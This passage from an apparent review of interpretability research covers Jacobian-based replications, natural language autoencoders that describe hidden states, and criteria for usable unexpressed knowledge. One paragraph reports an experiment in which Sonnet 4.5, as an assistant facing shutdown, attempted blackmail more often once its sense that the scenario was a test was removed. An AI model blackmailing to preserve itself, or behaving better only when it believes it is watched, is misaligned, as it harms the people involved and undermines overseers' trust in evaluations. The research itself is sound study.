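- Experiments with several languages and with misspelled words replicated.
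- In two-step factual questions, swapping the unstated concept worked, but swapping the answer always worked better.
- The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed.

Nanda suggests the failures may come from mistakes in the replication or from a weaker model. The result on factual questions matters more here. If a model represents "Paris" as roughly "France" plus "capital city", swapping France for China would change the answer without any intermediate step. The timing difference in Claude counts against this explanation, but the Qwen replication couldn't rule it out.

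Nanda also doubts some of the experiments in which the model writes at length. In one, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Removing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" cut from 71% to 3% how often it wrote that the scenario was a test, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180. The model may have stopped representing the scenario as a test. But the change may also have made it less likely to write such words, and their absence from its text could have affected what it did next. This worry applies less to the spider question, where the model writes only a number.

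There is still little independent work on other models. *JLence*, a reimplementation for four small Qwen and Gemma models, compared its Jacobians with the measured effects of small changes and found agreement to within 1–2%. This confirms that the Jacobians were calculated correctly, but not that the interpretation of them is right. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not work on that much older model. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how the effect depends on model size, so the results on Claude may not hold for the small models that have provided most of the evidence for hidden knowledge.

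### Turning hidden states into text

A list of single words can't express "this bus is made by Volvo Buses". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a study that Anthropic published in May, trained models to describe hidden states in sentences. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h in place of one of its input tokens and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Training reduces the squared error:

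L = E‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Before this training, both parts learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each hidden state. Without that step, the verbalizer writes nonsense. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variation between hidden states. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced that share only slightly, so the two parts do not seem to have developed a secret code.

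The researchers also used edited descriptions to steer the model. Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, reconstructed hidden states from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own hidden state. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In another test, the prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common. The edit didn't mention any number, so it can't have worked just by promoting a particular answer.

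These tests show that descriptions can capture something the model uses, but not that each statement in them is true. The descriptions often contained false claims about the text the model had read, and further training did not make these less frequent. For example, after the model read a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

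*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can identify a hidden state and still describe it wrongly. The problem is worse for hidden knowledge, because even a true statement may come from the verbalizer rather than the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state records only that the text mentions the Volvo B58. The verbalizer could recognise the bus, recall its maker from its own parameters, and write "a bus made by Volvo Buses". The reconstructor could then recover the hidden state perfectly because the description identifies the bus, so the result would not show that the hidden state contained the maker.

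Since the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model, the model's parameters might well contain the fact too. The method would then be a more complicated way of questioning the model again. But the summaries used to train the verbalizer come from another model and could add knowledge that the original model lacks. A cleaner test would teach a model invented facts, like those in the biographies, and build the verbalizer from a copy saved before that training. If the verbalizer never trained on those facts, it could state them reliably only by reading them from the hidden states.

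Later studies have tried to reduce the false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Training descriptions to distinguish between ranges of possible hidden states, instead of recovering a single one, kept the gains and limited the growth in unsupported details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, since a good overall reconstruction can hide a false one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested directly whether descriptions reveal knowledge that a model has not stated. Using hidden states from several layers and positions, along with other changes, improved the results. Long training made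 some results worse, so better reconstruction does not reliably mean better descriptions.

### When unexpressed knowledge is usable

Suppose a model has read about Anya Briar Forger, the invented employee of Meta Platforms, and names the wrong company when asked where she works. A probe nevertheless ranks Meta Platforms first. To justify calling this knowledge usable, researchers would need four kinds of evidence:

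- **The information comes from the model.** The probe has trained only on other people, and a classifier that sees just the text can't identify her employer.
- **The model acts on it without help.** Given an ordinary prompt that does not reveal the employer, the model does something that depends on it, such as saying that she works for a social media company.
- **Changing the information changes that behaviour.** If researchers exchange Meta Platforms for a bank in the hidden states, the model says that she works in banking. Equally large changes in random directions do not have this effect, and her birth date and university stay the same.
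- **The change does not simply insert the answer.** It works at an earlier layer than swapping "social media" for "banking" directly, as with the spider and its legs.

Removing or replacing information already in the hidden state tests whether the model was relying on it. Adding Meta Platforms to the hidden state and getting "social media" in return would only show that the model can use the name once someone supplies it, which is also true of a model that has never heard of Anya.

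Meeting only the second condition would show that the model can use the fact somehow, but the probe might be reading a different copy of it. Meeting only the first shows just that the information is decodable, which is all the evidence shows so far for facts like the maker of the Volvo B58. The experiments on Claude come closer to meeting the other three conditions, but they used facts that the model could state when asked.
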